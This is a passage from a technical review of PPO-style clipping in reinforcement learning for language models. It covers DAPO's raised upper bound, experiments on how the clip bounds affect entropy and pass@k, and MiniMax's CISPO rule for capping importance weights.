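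*DAPO* gives reasons for this choice but no experiment. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on the company's ProRL recipe for long training runs, varied the lower bound, though in the other direction. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ of 0.1 produced higher entropy than 0.2, consistent with DAPO's reasoning, but the runs with 0.2 learned better. The tighter bound had preserved variety partly by limiting how much the probability fell for tokens that should have become less likely.

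### How much looser the limit becomes

The table shows the theoretical effect of raising $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ from PPO's usual setting to DAPO's or to 0.4, the value NVIDIA chose, with $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ fixed at 0.2.

| $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | Most probability mass that can move at one position | Upper bound can act only on tokens below | Rounds needed to go from 0.01 to 0.5 |
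|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.83 | 22 |
| 0.28 | 0.117 | 0.78 | 16 |
| 0.40 | 0.133 | 0.71 | 12 |

The second column is the worst-case total variation, $ab/(a+b)$, assuming every token in the vocabulary stays within the bounds. With DAPO's setting, it reaches 0.117 when tokens with a combined probability of 0.42 rise to 0.53. Under the same assumption, the total variation could not exceed 0.2 even with no upper bound, because any probability some tokens gain must come from others, and none of those can lose more than a fifth of its own. This limit isn't guaranteed in real training, because the clip doesn't keep the whole vocabulary within the bounds.

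Raising the upper bound increases the quadratic penalty in the guarantee for finite answers by 36%, but that guarantee was already useless at PPO's usual setting, so DAPO lost nothing by weakening it.

The change looks larger in the last column. The figures there are based on the assumption that each round of sampling multiplies the token's probability by exactly the maximum ratio. The new policy then becomes the old policy for the next round. DAPO makes 16 updates per round, so 22 rounds are 352 updates and 16 rounds are 256. Small differences in the bound compound across rounds, which may be why people who train models find training more sensitive to the setting than the total variation suggests.

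Some tokens will rise in probability faster than this schedule, because the clip allows overshoot. Others will go unreinforced for a long time, because training can reinforce a token only after sampling it. For a token with probability 0.01, sampling is often a tighter limit than the clip. Even if all 16 answers to a prompt passed through the same point in the text, the chance that any of them contained that token there would be about 15%.

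In absolute terms, clip-higher gives the most extra room to tokens that are already likely, although the argument for it was about unlikely ones. Raising the bound from 1.2 to 1.28 adds 0.08 times the token's old probability. A token at 0.01 may now rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012, a gain of 0.0008. A token at 0.5 may rise to 0.64 instead of 0.60, a gain of 0.04, or fifty times as much. The gain is largest, at about 0.06, for a token that already has a probability of 0.78.

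The original clip allows a token with probability 0.5 to gain 0.1. For a token at 0.01 to gain as much, the upper bound on the ratio would have to be 11. That corresponds to an $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ of 10, the value *DeepSeek-R1* used in its first RL stage. An $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ of 0.28 is a small change by comparison, and it still allows common tokens to gain more probability than rare ones.

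### What the ablation can establish

*DAPO* tested its techniques by adding them one after another to GRPO. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, and scored it by averaging over 32 attempts at the AIME 2024 problems.

| Recipe | What the addition does | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 30 | – |
| + overlong filtering | Ignores answers that hit the length limit | 36 | +6 |
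| + clip-higher | Raises the upper bound to 1.28 | 38 | +2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | Lowers the reward gradually as an answer nears the limit | 41 | +3 |
| + token-level loss | Weights all tokens equally, so long answers count for more | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | Replaces prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 | +8 |

DeepSeek's own RL run on the same base model had scored 47, and DAPO passed it with half as many training steps.

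Clip-higher is the best-known part of the recipe, but it accounts for only 2 of the 20 points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 2 points are a little more than half a problem. Averaging over 32 attempts removes most of the randomness in answering but not the randomness in training, since a second run with a different random seed would produce a different model. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) reports variation across training seeds of between 0.3 and 1.7 points, depending on the method and the benchmark. Its models and tests were different, but if the variation here is similar, a 2-point gain between two single runs is suggestive at most.

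The order of the additions matters too. The table shows how much clip-higher added to a recipe that already had overlong filtering but none of the techniques listed below clip-higher. It covers six of the 32 possible combinations of the five techniques. The effects of clip-higher and dynamic sampling are especially hard to separate from the table, because both techniques deal with groups of identical answers. Clip-higher is supposed to make such groups rarer, and dynamic sampling throws them out and draws new prompts. Clip-higher might have added less if dynamic sampling had come first. It is equally possible that dynamic sampling gained 8 points only because clip-higher had kept enough variety for it to find mixed groups.

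The gain from dynamic sampling, the largest in the table, didn't carry over to another setting. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Dynamic sampling added more than 25% to the computing time of each step and limited accuracy after about step 75. The best results came from DAPO without dynamic sampling. Lian didn't test clip-higher separately, but suggests that its effect may vary from case to case.

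So the ablation supports the full recipe much better than it supports any single change in it. It gives a reason to try a higher bound and weak evidence that the higher bound helped here.

### Adoption, and what else the recipes kept

Other developers still adopted clip-higher quickly. Mistral's *Magistral* (June 2025) lists it under the heading "Relaxing the trust region's upper bound" and uses it to control entropy. While training Magistral Medium, the team moved $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ between 0.26 and 0.28 to keep entropy stable. For Magistral Small they set it to 0.3, because that model had first been trained on Medium's written-out solutions and its answers had much lower entropy. Going from 0.26 to 0.28 raises the worst-case total variation only from 0.113 to 0.117, yet the team describes careful tuning of the value as crucial for stability.

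Mistral had tried to control entropy more directly with an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards the model for keeping its distribution spread out. On a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on math, entropy fell despite the bonus. When code was added to the data, entropy exploded with the same coefficient. Raising $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ worked better in both cases. The team also tried a KL penalty that used a moving average of the policy's own weights as the reference model, but found it simpler to drop the penalty and adjust the clip by hand.

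*Magistral* makes one update per batch, which would normally mean the clip has no effect. But its training is asynchronous, so the ratios can still differ from 1. To limit staleness, the team also kept the number of answers in progress to at most twice the batch size, and it avoided splitting batches after finding that performance fell with more than two updates per batch.

NVIDIA raised the bound further and kept more of the other restraints. *Scaling Up RL* sets $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.4 and makes four updates per round of sampling. In the paper's ablation, 0.4 gave the highest validation scores and reduced entropy collapse. The paper keeps ProRL's KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, and the team reset the reference model and the optimizer when validation scores fell or stopped improving. NVIDIA argues that the groups who dropped the penalty were mostly training base models,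 while it started from a model that could already reason coherently and so had more to lose if the policy drifted. In a separate comparison, the KL penalty, clip-higher and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced entropy collapse, and NVIDIA combined the first two.

*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) found that GRPO deteriorated sharply at the same value of 0.4. Average accuracy was 56.4% with $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ at 0.28 and 56.6% at 0.32, so the moderate increase made almost no difference. The paper attributes the deterioration at 0.4 to the higher bound making updates larger without giving any control over what the model explores. NVIDIA's penalty and resets may have made 0.4 workable, but neither study isolates their effect.

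By July 2025, a raised upper bound was part of the standard GRPO baseline against which new methods were compared. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced GSPO, gave its GRPO baseline a lower bound of 0.2 and an upper bound of 0.27, and describes these values as carefully tuned for a fair comparison. The baseline made four updates per batch on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and it needed routing replay to converge properly. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also sets the upper bound slightly above the lower one and has no KL penalty.

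The values have hardly changed since. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) uses 0.2 and 0.28 for its GRPO runs. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) uses the same values and keeps a KL penalty against a frozen reference model. *Mind the Domain Gap* (November 2026) reports 0.2 and 0.3 with a KL coefficient of 0.01, a hundred times NVIDIA's. It also adds a second clip, which drops the gradient of a token from a wrong answer once the token's ratio exceeds 3. PPO sets no limit in that case. Many developers have thus adopted DAPO's bound but kept the reference model that DAPO abandoned.

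A recipe can list a clipping bound that has no effect. *GLM-5* (2026) lists 0.2 and 0.28 for the reasoning stage of a large model, with no KL penalty and with a filter that discards any token whose probabilities in the training and inference engines differ by more than a factor of two. But it also describes this stage as entirely on-policy, in which case neither a ceiling of 1.28 nor one of 1.2 has any effect.

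## Whether a higher upper bound preserves exploration

DAPO argues for clip-higher on the grounds that PPO's upper bound lowers entropy by limiting how much the probabilities of rare tokens can rise, and that a model with higher entropy explores more and so learns to reason better. Later experiments tested both claims and found much stronger support for the one about entropy than the one about reasoning.

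### The clip under random rewards

Entropy tends to fall during training even without a clip, because rewarding correct answers concentrates probability on them. Park, Kim and colleagues separated the clip's effect from the reward's by training models on random rewards (*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A coin flip decided whether each answer scored 1 or 0, so an answer's advantage did not depend on its quality. Without a clip, the upward and downward pushes on each token's probability would cancel on average, so any steady change in entropy must come from the clip.

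Suppose every advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A token whose ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2 gets an average push of zero. Above 1.2, the clip removes the token's gradient when the advantage is +1 and keeps it when the advantage is −1, so the average push is −0.5. Below 0.8, the clip does the reverse, and the average push is +0.5.

The effect of these pushes on entropy depends on how probable the token is. A token's surprise is $-\ln \pi_\theta$, and entropy is the average surprise, so entropy rises when probability moves to a token more surprising than average and falls when it moves to a less surprising one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their surprises are 0.11 and 2.30, and the entropy is 0.33. Raising the rare token's probability to 0.12 increases the entropy to 0.37, and lowering it to 0.08 reduces the entropy to 0.28. The usual bounds start to act at these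 two probabilities, so the upper bound blocks moves that would raise entropy further, and the lower bound blocks moves that would reduce it further.

The argument holds only if most clipped tokens are rare. DAPO's measurements showed this for the upper bound. At the lower bound, a token with probability 0.9 would have to fall to 0.72 before clipping took effect.

Park and colleagues turned this into a theorem about the change in entropy from one small update. With random rewards, one version of it reduces to

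$$\Delta H \approx c\,\big[\,p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}} - H)\; -\; p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}} - H)\,\big].$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ is the total current probability of the tokens whose ratios are below the lower bound, and $S_{\text{low}}$ is their average surprise. The other pair gives the same quantities for tokens whose ratios are above the upper bound. The positive constant $c$ combines the learning rate, the size of the advantages and how often the text comes up. If the clipped tokens are more surprising than average, the lower bound raises entropy and the upper bound lowers it. With real rewards, the theorem adds a term for the reward's own effect and weights the clipped tokens by their advantages.

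The two effects don't necessarily cancel when both widths are 0.2. In the random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, the upper bound had the stronger effect and entropy fell. One possible reason is that the formula weights tokens by their current probability, so a token that has risen past 1.2 times its old probability counts for more than one that started at the same probability and fell below 0.8 times. Tightening or loosening either bound moved entropy in the predicted direction. With equal bounds, entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

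### Where the theorem applies

The formula alone doesn't establish the direction of each bound's effect. To derive it, Park and colleagues assume that one "head" token already has nearly all the probability. They treat the model as a table with a separate adjustable number for every token after every text, and they analyze the state after one update from a single sample of the head token.

The proof requires the head token to have a minimum probability that depends on the vocabulary size. With 150,000 tokens, the usual clip widths and a small learning rate, that minimum is about 98.7%. When Park and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school math problems, the top token had at least 99% of the probability at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The guarantee therefore covers most positions, but only those where the model is nearly certain of the next token.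 It does not cover points in the reasoning where two or three continuations are plausible. The same effect could still occur there, because the proof's condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

An experiment with an untrained network supports the head-token explanation. A model with random weights spreads its probability almost evenly, so every token is about as surprising as the average and both terms in the formula are close to zero. Park and colleagues trained such a model on random rewards, using clip widths of 0.02 because ratios rarely reached the usual bounds. Its entropy changed by less than 0.0001 over 30 passes through the data. The clip's effect on entropy therefore comes from the uneven distributions that pretraining produces.

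Real models share weights between tokens and are trained with AdamW, an optimizer that carries over information from earlier steps. To check the theorem under those conditions, Park and colleagues made one ordinary update to a Qwen2.5-3B model with real GRPO advantages, then made four copies of the complete training state. Each copy made the same second update under a different clip setting: no clip, only the lower bound, only the upper bound, or both. Averaged over 18 starting points, adding the upper bound lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and adding the lower bound raised it by 0.0005 to 0.0006. Because the copies differed only in the clip, this is the cleanest evidence that the clip causes these changes.

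### Entropy and pass@k on real problems

In full training runs with real rewards, the bounds changed entropy in the same directions. Removing the upper bound left Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with more entropy than the ordinary clip did, and removing the lower bound left it with less. But entropy still fell without the upper bound, whereas it had risen under random rewards, so the clip is only one cause of entropy collapse.

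Researchers often measure exploration with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Mean@k is the average accuracy of those attempts. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO's math problems, with three runs per setting, and averaged the results over four math benchmarks.

| Clip | Pass@32 | Mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds, widths of 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
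| No lower bound | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper bound | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Without the upper bound, the model solved more of the problems at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32), but a single attempt was no more likely to succeed. The 5-point gain in pass@32 is nearly twice the standard deviation between runs, and most of it comes from the two AIME exams and AMC 2023, another competition. On MATH500, a broader set of problems, the score fell slightly and varied a lot between runs.

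A higher pass@32 is useful for further training, because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when every sampled answer is wrong, but it is less useful to someone who wants one reliable answer. Park and colleagues found the same split when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of bounds. Entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 and had no clear relationship with mean@32. Entropy was also sensitive to small changes in the lower bound. With $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.1, it exploded at all three upper bounds they tried, but at 0.15 it didn't.

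### Raised, lowered, tightened and absent clips

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared five clip settings on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in math. They made four updates per batch and averaged each model's scores over five math benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem.

| Setting | $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
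|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Clip-higher | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Clip-lower | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Clip-tighter | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No clip | – | – | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

The entropies follow the order that Park and colleagues' theorem would suggest. Raising the upper bound increased entropy, loosening the lower bound reduced it, and tightening the lower bound increased it. Removing both bounds left more entropy than the default did, which fits the finding that the upper bound has the stronger effect. For pretrained models, the direction in which each bound moves entropy is well established by this field's standards, with support from a proof for idealized conditions, a controlled one-update test and full training runs on several models.

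Clip-higher ended with thirty times the default's entropy but scored a point lower on average. On AIME 2024 it scored higher, 33.3% against 31.4%. That is almost the same gain as in DAPO's ablation, which used only that exam. On AMC 2023, however, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 67.6% with clip-higher, enough to cancel the gains elsewhere. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark outside the training data, accuracy was 5.9% with clip-higher and 12.4% with the default. The figures come without error ranges, so differences of a point or two may be noise, but the drop in coding is harder to explain that way.

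Jin and colleagues also varied the number of updates per batch. With a single update, the clip never takes effect, yet entropy still fell by about two thirds, from 0.37 before training to 0.12 at the end. With four updates and the default clip, it fell to 0.018. Under clip-higher, extra updates made entropy rise faster. The clip therefore has more influence on entropy as the data becomes staler.

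They trace that loss to tokens with positive advantages. Likely tokens fill most of every answer, so rewarding an answer mainly makes likely tokens likelier. Final entropy was 0.015 when the team trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or above, and 0.88 when it trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or below. Even dropping the gradients of a few randomly chosen positive-advantage tokens raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.058.

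PPO's upper bound also drops gradients from positive-advantage tokens, but it lowers entropy because it affects different tokens. A random choice mostly picks tokens that are already likely, and leaving those alone slows the concentration of probability, whereas the upper bound mostly picks rare tokens, whose rise would have spread the probability out. This supports the part of DAPO's argument that says the clip restrains the wrong tokens, at least if the aim is to keep entropy up.

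### Why the benefit depends on the model

The upper bound can matter only if ratios reach it. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduced popular RL techniques one at a time in the same software, and compared upper bounds of 1.20 and 1.28 on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It tested each size as a base model and as an aligned model, which had been trained further after pretraining.

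The higher bound slowed the fall in entropy and improved accuracy in the aligned models, but in the base models it had little effect on entropy and sometimes reduced accuracy. Liu and colleagues point out that clipping affected only about 0.3% of the base models' tokens, so raising the bound could change little. They also suggest that base models are less able to find good new solutions even with a higher bound.

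DAPO trained a base model, so the difference can't depend only on whether a model is base or aligned. DAPO made 16 updates per round of sampling, which gives ratios more time to reach the bound, and its model was four times the size of the larger one here. The share of clipped tokens, which a developer can measure directly, is probably a better guide than the type of model.

The best upper bound varied with model size too. Liu and colleagues tried values up to 1.32 on the aligned models. The 4-billion-parameter model improved steadily as the bound rose and did best at 1.32, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 1.28. Liu and colleagues describe the steady improvement as something like a scaling law for small models, but two model sizes are too few to establish one.

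They also found that with the upper bound at 1.20, the most frequently clipped tokens included "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new step in an argument. At 1.28 the clip acted less often, and mostly on common words and punctuation such as "is", "the" and the comma. This gives some support to the idea of exploration tokens, since a model that can't learn to write "but" more often may be slower to learn to question its own work. It doesn't establish that freeing these words improved the aligned models, because the higher bound also freed all the other tokens with probability ratios between 1.20 and 1.28.

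### Removing the bounds only for rare tokens

If clip-higher works by clipping rare tokens less often, removing the upper bound for rare tokens alone should give most of the benefit. Qi and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DAPO's math data. Their baseline already used clip-higher, with widths of 0.2 and 0.28. They kept those bounds for every token with a probability of at least 0.1 when sampled, and removed one or both bounds for the rest.

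Removing only the upper bound kept entropy high, but the model learned hardly any faster than the baseline. Removing only the lower bound made it learn much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and the reward dropped. Removing both bounds let it learn quickly and remain stable, and was the best of the three variants.

The entropy results match the theorem's prediction, but the learning speeds are harder to reconcile with DAPO's explanation because the lower bound slowed learning most. Without that bound, training can suppress bad choices more fully within one round. Qi and colleagues say this finding goes against the intuition behind clip-higher, and they link it to earlier evidence that learning from bad examples speeds up preference training.

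DAPO kept the lower bound in place to prevent collapse, and the run without it did collapse. But DAPO did not consider loosening both bounds together. This evidence suggests that loosening the lower bound speeds up learning by letting rare tokens become less likely, while loosening the upper bound lets other rare tokens become more likely, which replaces entropy that would otherwise be lost. NVIDIA's comparison of lower bounds also suggests this.

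This result may not extend far, because the model is small and the curves show reward on the training problems, which can improve without a matching gain on new ones. The variant without an upper bound also started from 1.28, so the experiment doesn't show how much raising the bound from 1.20 to 1.28 had already helped. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, which removed both bounds for all tokens, accuracy on new problems was the same as with the default clip. Qi and colleagues' test is mainly evidence about the speed of learning rather than the quality of the final model.

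### Whether entropy is the right target

Entropy is easy to measure during training, and developers such as Mistral adjust the clip to keep it steady. That is sensible if entropy is a good stand-in for the ability to find new solutions, but it wasn't in one experiment from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Khatri, Madaan and colleagues ran their ScaleRL training recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. The two runs had nearly identical entropy at each step, yet the larger batch gave much better results on AIME 2024 throughout training. By fitting a curve to each run, the team estimated that the pass rate on held-out problems would level off at 61.0% with the smaller batch and 64.5% with the larger one, with an error margin of about 2 points.

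So two models can have the same entropy and different abilities, which means entropy does not reliably predict the score across recipes. It is still unclear whether raising entropy alone would help, because batch size also affects many other things, including how noisy each update is.

Jin and colleagues came closer to testing that. They added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy ended at 0.31 instead of 0.018, average accuracy was 45.4% instead of 45.0%, and pass@64 was 2.5 points higher. This is useful evidence that a model can gain accuracy without giving up entropy. The results only weakly support the idea that more entropy improves accuracy, because another method in the same comparison, which added an entropy term to the advantage, scored 45.5% with a final entropy of only 0.017.

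The sign of the association also depended on the task and the model. Across Jin and colleagues' training methods for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench and +0.63 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. (A rank correlation of 1 means two orderings agree completely, and −1 means they are reversed.) For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was −0.83 on IF-Eval.

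Park and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which training on random rewards improved Qwen models but did little for Llama or OLMo. In their own runs, random rewards lowered entropy in all three families. They suggest that the lower entropy may itself explain Qwen's improvement, perhaps by making the model settle on answers it already favored. If so, a loss of entropy can raise a model's benchmark score even when the model learns nothing from the rewards, depending on what it knew beforehand.

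Raising the upper bound too far can also reduce performance. When Khatri and colleagues varied $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ in DAPO's objective, the estimated final pass rate rose to a peak and then declined. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* reported a similar decline at a high bound. Both results are compatible with the idea that too little entropy leaves too little useful variety in training and too much fills the batch with poor answers. They don't establish that entropy is the cause, because a higher bound also permits larger changes to the policy.

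## CISPO: limiting the weight of a token instead of dropping it

Raising the upper bound lets a rare token's probability rise a little further before PPO's clip removes the token's gradient. The Chinese company MiniMax considered this insufficient, so its algorithm, CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling), keeps every token's gradient and limits only the weight that multiplies it.

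### Rare tokens under sixteen updates

MiniMax ran into the problem while developing MiniMax-M1, a mixture-of-experts model with 456 billion parameters, about 46 billion of them active per token. Most of its layers use a form of attention (the operation that lets a model draw on earlier text) that needs less compute to generate very long answers. In early experiments that applied RL directly to a base model, MiniMax (2025) found that GRPO hurt performance and failed to bring out long chains of reasoning. After a series of ablations, the team attributed this to the clip.

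The affected tokens included "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often mark the point where a solution rechecks a step or changes direction. The base model gave these words low probabilities, so their ratios rose quickly. According to MiniMax, the first update after sampling pushed their ratios past the upper bound, so they contributed nothing to later updates. MiniMax made 16 updates per round of sampling, so these words in good answers could be left out of as many as 15.

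The team found DAPO's higher bound less effective in this setup. For a rare token, the ratio is roughly $e$ raised to the change in its logit, so it reaches 1.20 when the logit rises by 0.18 and 1.28 when it rises by 0.25. An update that moves a token past the first bound will therefore often move it past the second. But the number of updates can't be the whole explanation, because DAPO also makes 16 updates per round and reports a benefit from the higher bound.

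MiniMax says the clipping was especially severe in its hybrid architecture, which also had an unusually large mismatch between the training and inference engines. The correlation between the two engines' token probabilities was only about 0.9 until the team raised the numerical precision of the output layer, which brought it to about 0.99. Such a mismatch can add noise to the ratios and push tokens past a bound before the model has learned anything, although MiniMax doesn't make that connection. MiniMax also doesn't report how many tokens were clipped, so the evidence for its diagnosis is its own description and the results of the rule it designed in response.

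### From REINFORCE to CISPO

CISPO starts from REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, whose objective for one token is $\hat A \log \pi_\theta$. Since the answers come from the old policy, the token ratio $\rho$ has to enter as a weight:

$$\text{sg}(\rho)\,\hat A\,\log \pi_\theta .$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds $\rho$ fixed during differentiation, so the gradient is $\rho\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. PPO's objective has the same gradient when the clip is inactive.

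The stop-gradient matters because $\rho$ depends on the model's weights. Without it, the product rule would give

$$\rho\,\hat A\,(1+\log \pi_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta .$$

For a token with probability 0.01, the bracket is 1 − 4.6 = −3.6. Training would then make a rare token less likely because it appeared in a correct answer.

The last step is to cap the weight. With $C = 1+\varepsilon^{IS}_{\text{high}}$, each token contributes

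$$\min(\rho, C)\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta .$$

PPO also replaces a large ratio with a constant, but it differentiates the ratio itself, and a constant has no gradient. CISPO differentiates the log-probability and uses the ratio only as a multiplier, so capping the ratio leaves the gradient in place. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Apple's RL software, describes GRPO's clip as a gradient mask and CISPO's as a regularizer. It also says that CISPO keeps the weights near 1, which doesn't match how MiniMax used it. MiniMax's formula includes a lower bound on the weight, but the team disabled it by setting $\varepsilon^{IS}_{\text{low}}$ to a large value. The team tuned only the cap, and the algorithm section of its report doesn't give the cap's value.

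The table compares the two rules using an illustrative cap of 5. Each entry is the number that multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$.

| Advantage | Ratio | PPO, bounds 0.8 and 1.28 | CISPO, cap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| +1 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | 8 | −8 | −5 |

CISPO is looser than PPO wherever PPO's entry is zero. It is stricter in the last row, because PPO doesn't limit the weight of a token from a wrong answer.

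Capping the weight makes the gradient slightly biased, as MiniMax acknowledges. In the earlier "wait" example, a weight of 2 gave the correct average score of 0.4, but a cap of 1.5 would lower the estimate to 0.3. Capping also makes the gradient less noisy, because the cap in the table gives a token with a ratio of 100 a weight of only 5.

CISPO computes advantages as GRPO does and takes its equal weighting of tokens, dynamic sampling and length penalty from DAPO. It has no KL penalty.

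### What still restrains the policy

CISPO has no mask, so other things have to slow the policy down, and they differ for penalized and rewarded tokens.

As a penalized token's probability falls, the ratio that weights its update falls too, so each further push is weaker. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain that without the ratio, the objective has no maximum, because making a wrong answer even less likely always increases it, and the model eventually degenerates.

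Suppose a token has probability 0.01 and appears at the same place in a wrong answer in each of the 16 mini-batches. Its advantage is −1, and each update lowers its logit by 0.3 times the weight times $(1-\pi_\theta)$, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the token's own logit. The step is large for a real training run, but it makes the differences easy to see. PPO drops the gradient after the first update, which leaves the probability at 0.0074. CISPO lowers it to 0.0017 by the sixteenth update, and a gradient with no ratio lowers it to 0.00008. The ratio therefore restrains the policy, though less than PPO's lower bound does. When *DISPO* (Karaman, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) kept the weight for wrong answers from falling below 1, the model's answers shrank towards zero length.

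For a rewarded token, the weight instead grows with the token's probability until it reaches the cap, and then stays there. The next table shows the same token in 16 good answers, with an advantage of +1.

| Probability after | PPO, bound 1.28 | CISPO, cap 1 | CISPO, cap 2 | CISPO, cap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 4 updates | 0.013 | 0.032 | 0.061 | 0.091 |
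| 8 updates | 0.013 | 0.093 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 16 updates | 0.013 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Under PPO, the first update raises the token's probability ratio to 1.34, and clipping drops the token from the other 15 mini-batches. MiniMax objected to PPO dropping tokens in this way. Under CISPO with a cap of 5, the token finishes the round at 94 times its old probability. A lower cap slows this rise by limiting the token's weight in each update, but it doesn't stop the updates once the token reaches a certain probability.

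The factor $(1-\pi_\theta)$ eventually slows the rise in a rewarded token's probability, because it shrinks as that probability approaches 1. Karaman and colleagues also observe that likely tokens have weak gradients however large the weight. Before the probability gets that high, the speed depends on the learning rate. The next round of sampling then resets the ratio to 1 and provides new evidence. If the token now appears in nearly every answer, right or wrong, the advantages largely cancel and the updates raise its probability less.

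The example leaves out wrong answers in the same batch that contain the token, which would push the token's probability back down. It also leaves out gradient clipping, which MiniMax used as a separate safeguard to scale down an entire update when its size exceeds a threshold.

### The missing mask

MiniMax writes in its report that CISPO "abandons the trust region constraint" and clips the importance weights instead. PPO's clip never enforced a trust region in TRPO's sense, but it did discourage updates that would carry the policy far from the old one. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes this purpose from a second one, which is to keep samples with very high ratios from making the gradient noisy. CISPO still limits this noise but gives up most of the clip's restraint on how far the policy moves.

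The same report contains a formula that can bring the brake back. MiniMax multiplies each token's contribution by a mask:

$$M\,\min(\rho, C)\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta ,$$

where $M$ is the PPO mask defined earlier. Setting $M=1$ for every token gives CISPO. Keeping the mask and removing the cap gives PPO's gradient exactly. With both in place, the rule is PPO plus a limit on the weight of tokens from wrong answers, which is the form that Qi and colleagues used for their PPO-style baseline.

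The mask's bounds and the cap are separate settings, despite their similar symbols. A developer could cap the weight at 2 and drop a rewarded token's gradient only once its ratio passes 3. The token in the example above would then stop at 0.035, after three updates, instead of at 0.013 or 0.79. MiniMax offers the formula as a way to choose which tokens lose their gradients, but used plain CISPO in its own experiments.

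### The comparison with DAPO

MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO by training Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in the DAPO paper, on that paper's math problems. On AIME 2024, CISPO scored higher than both after the same number of training steps, and it matched DAPO's score in half the steps.

The comparison with DAPO is more informative than one with GRPO alone. CISPO borrows dynamic sampling and the length penalty from DAPO, and neither method has a KL penalty, so the main remaining difference is how they treat the ratio. The effect is also large, and halving the number of steps would save a lot of money on a big run.

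The evidence for a general claim is limited. MiniMax shows one training curve per method on one exam of 30 problems, without reporting variation across random seeds. It also measures efficiency in steps instead of computing time. MiniMax developed CISPO and ran the baselines itself, and its report doesn't describe how much each one was tuned. CISPO lets rewarded tokens move much further in each round, which might explain some of its speed. If so, a higher learning rate could have helped DAPO catch up.

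The result also doesn't show which part of CISPO helped. CISPO keeps the gradients of rewarded tokens whose ratios are above the upper bound, as intended. But it also keeps the gradients of penalized tokens whose ratios are below the lower bound, and it caps the weights of penalized tokens whose ratios are high. Qi and colleagues' experiments on rare tokens suggest that keeping the gradients of penalized tokens below the lower bound may matter a lot for the speed of learning. MiniMax could have separated the effects by using its unified formula to switch the mask on for one sign of the advantage at a time, but the report doesn't include such a test.

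Another limitation is that Qwen2.5-32B is a dense model, which uses all its weights to compute every token. Lambert expects CISPO and GSPO to have the most impact on large mixture-of-experts models, where the token ratios are unstable, and less on small academic experiments. MiniMax did train the mixture-of-experts model M1 with CISPO, on 512 GPUs over three weeks at an estimated rental cost of $0.53 million. This shows that CISPO can work at that scale, but there was no matching full-scale DAPO run to compare it with.

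### Truncated importance sampling before CISPO

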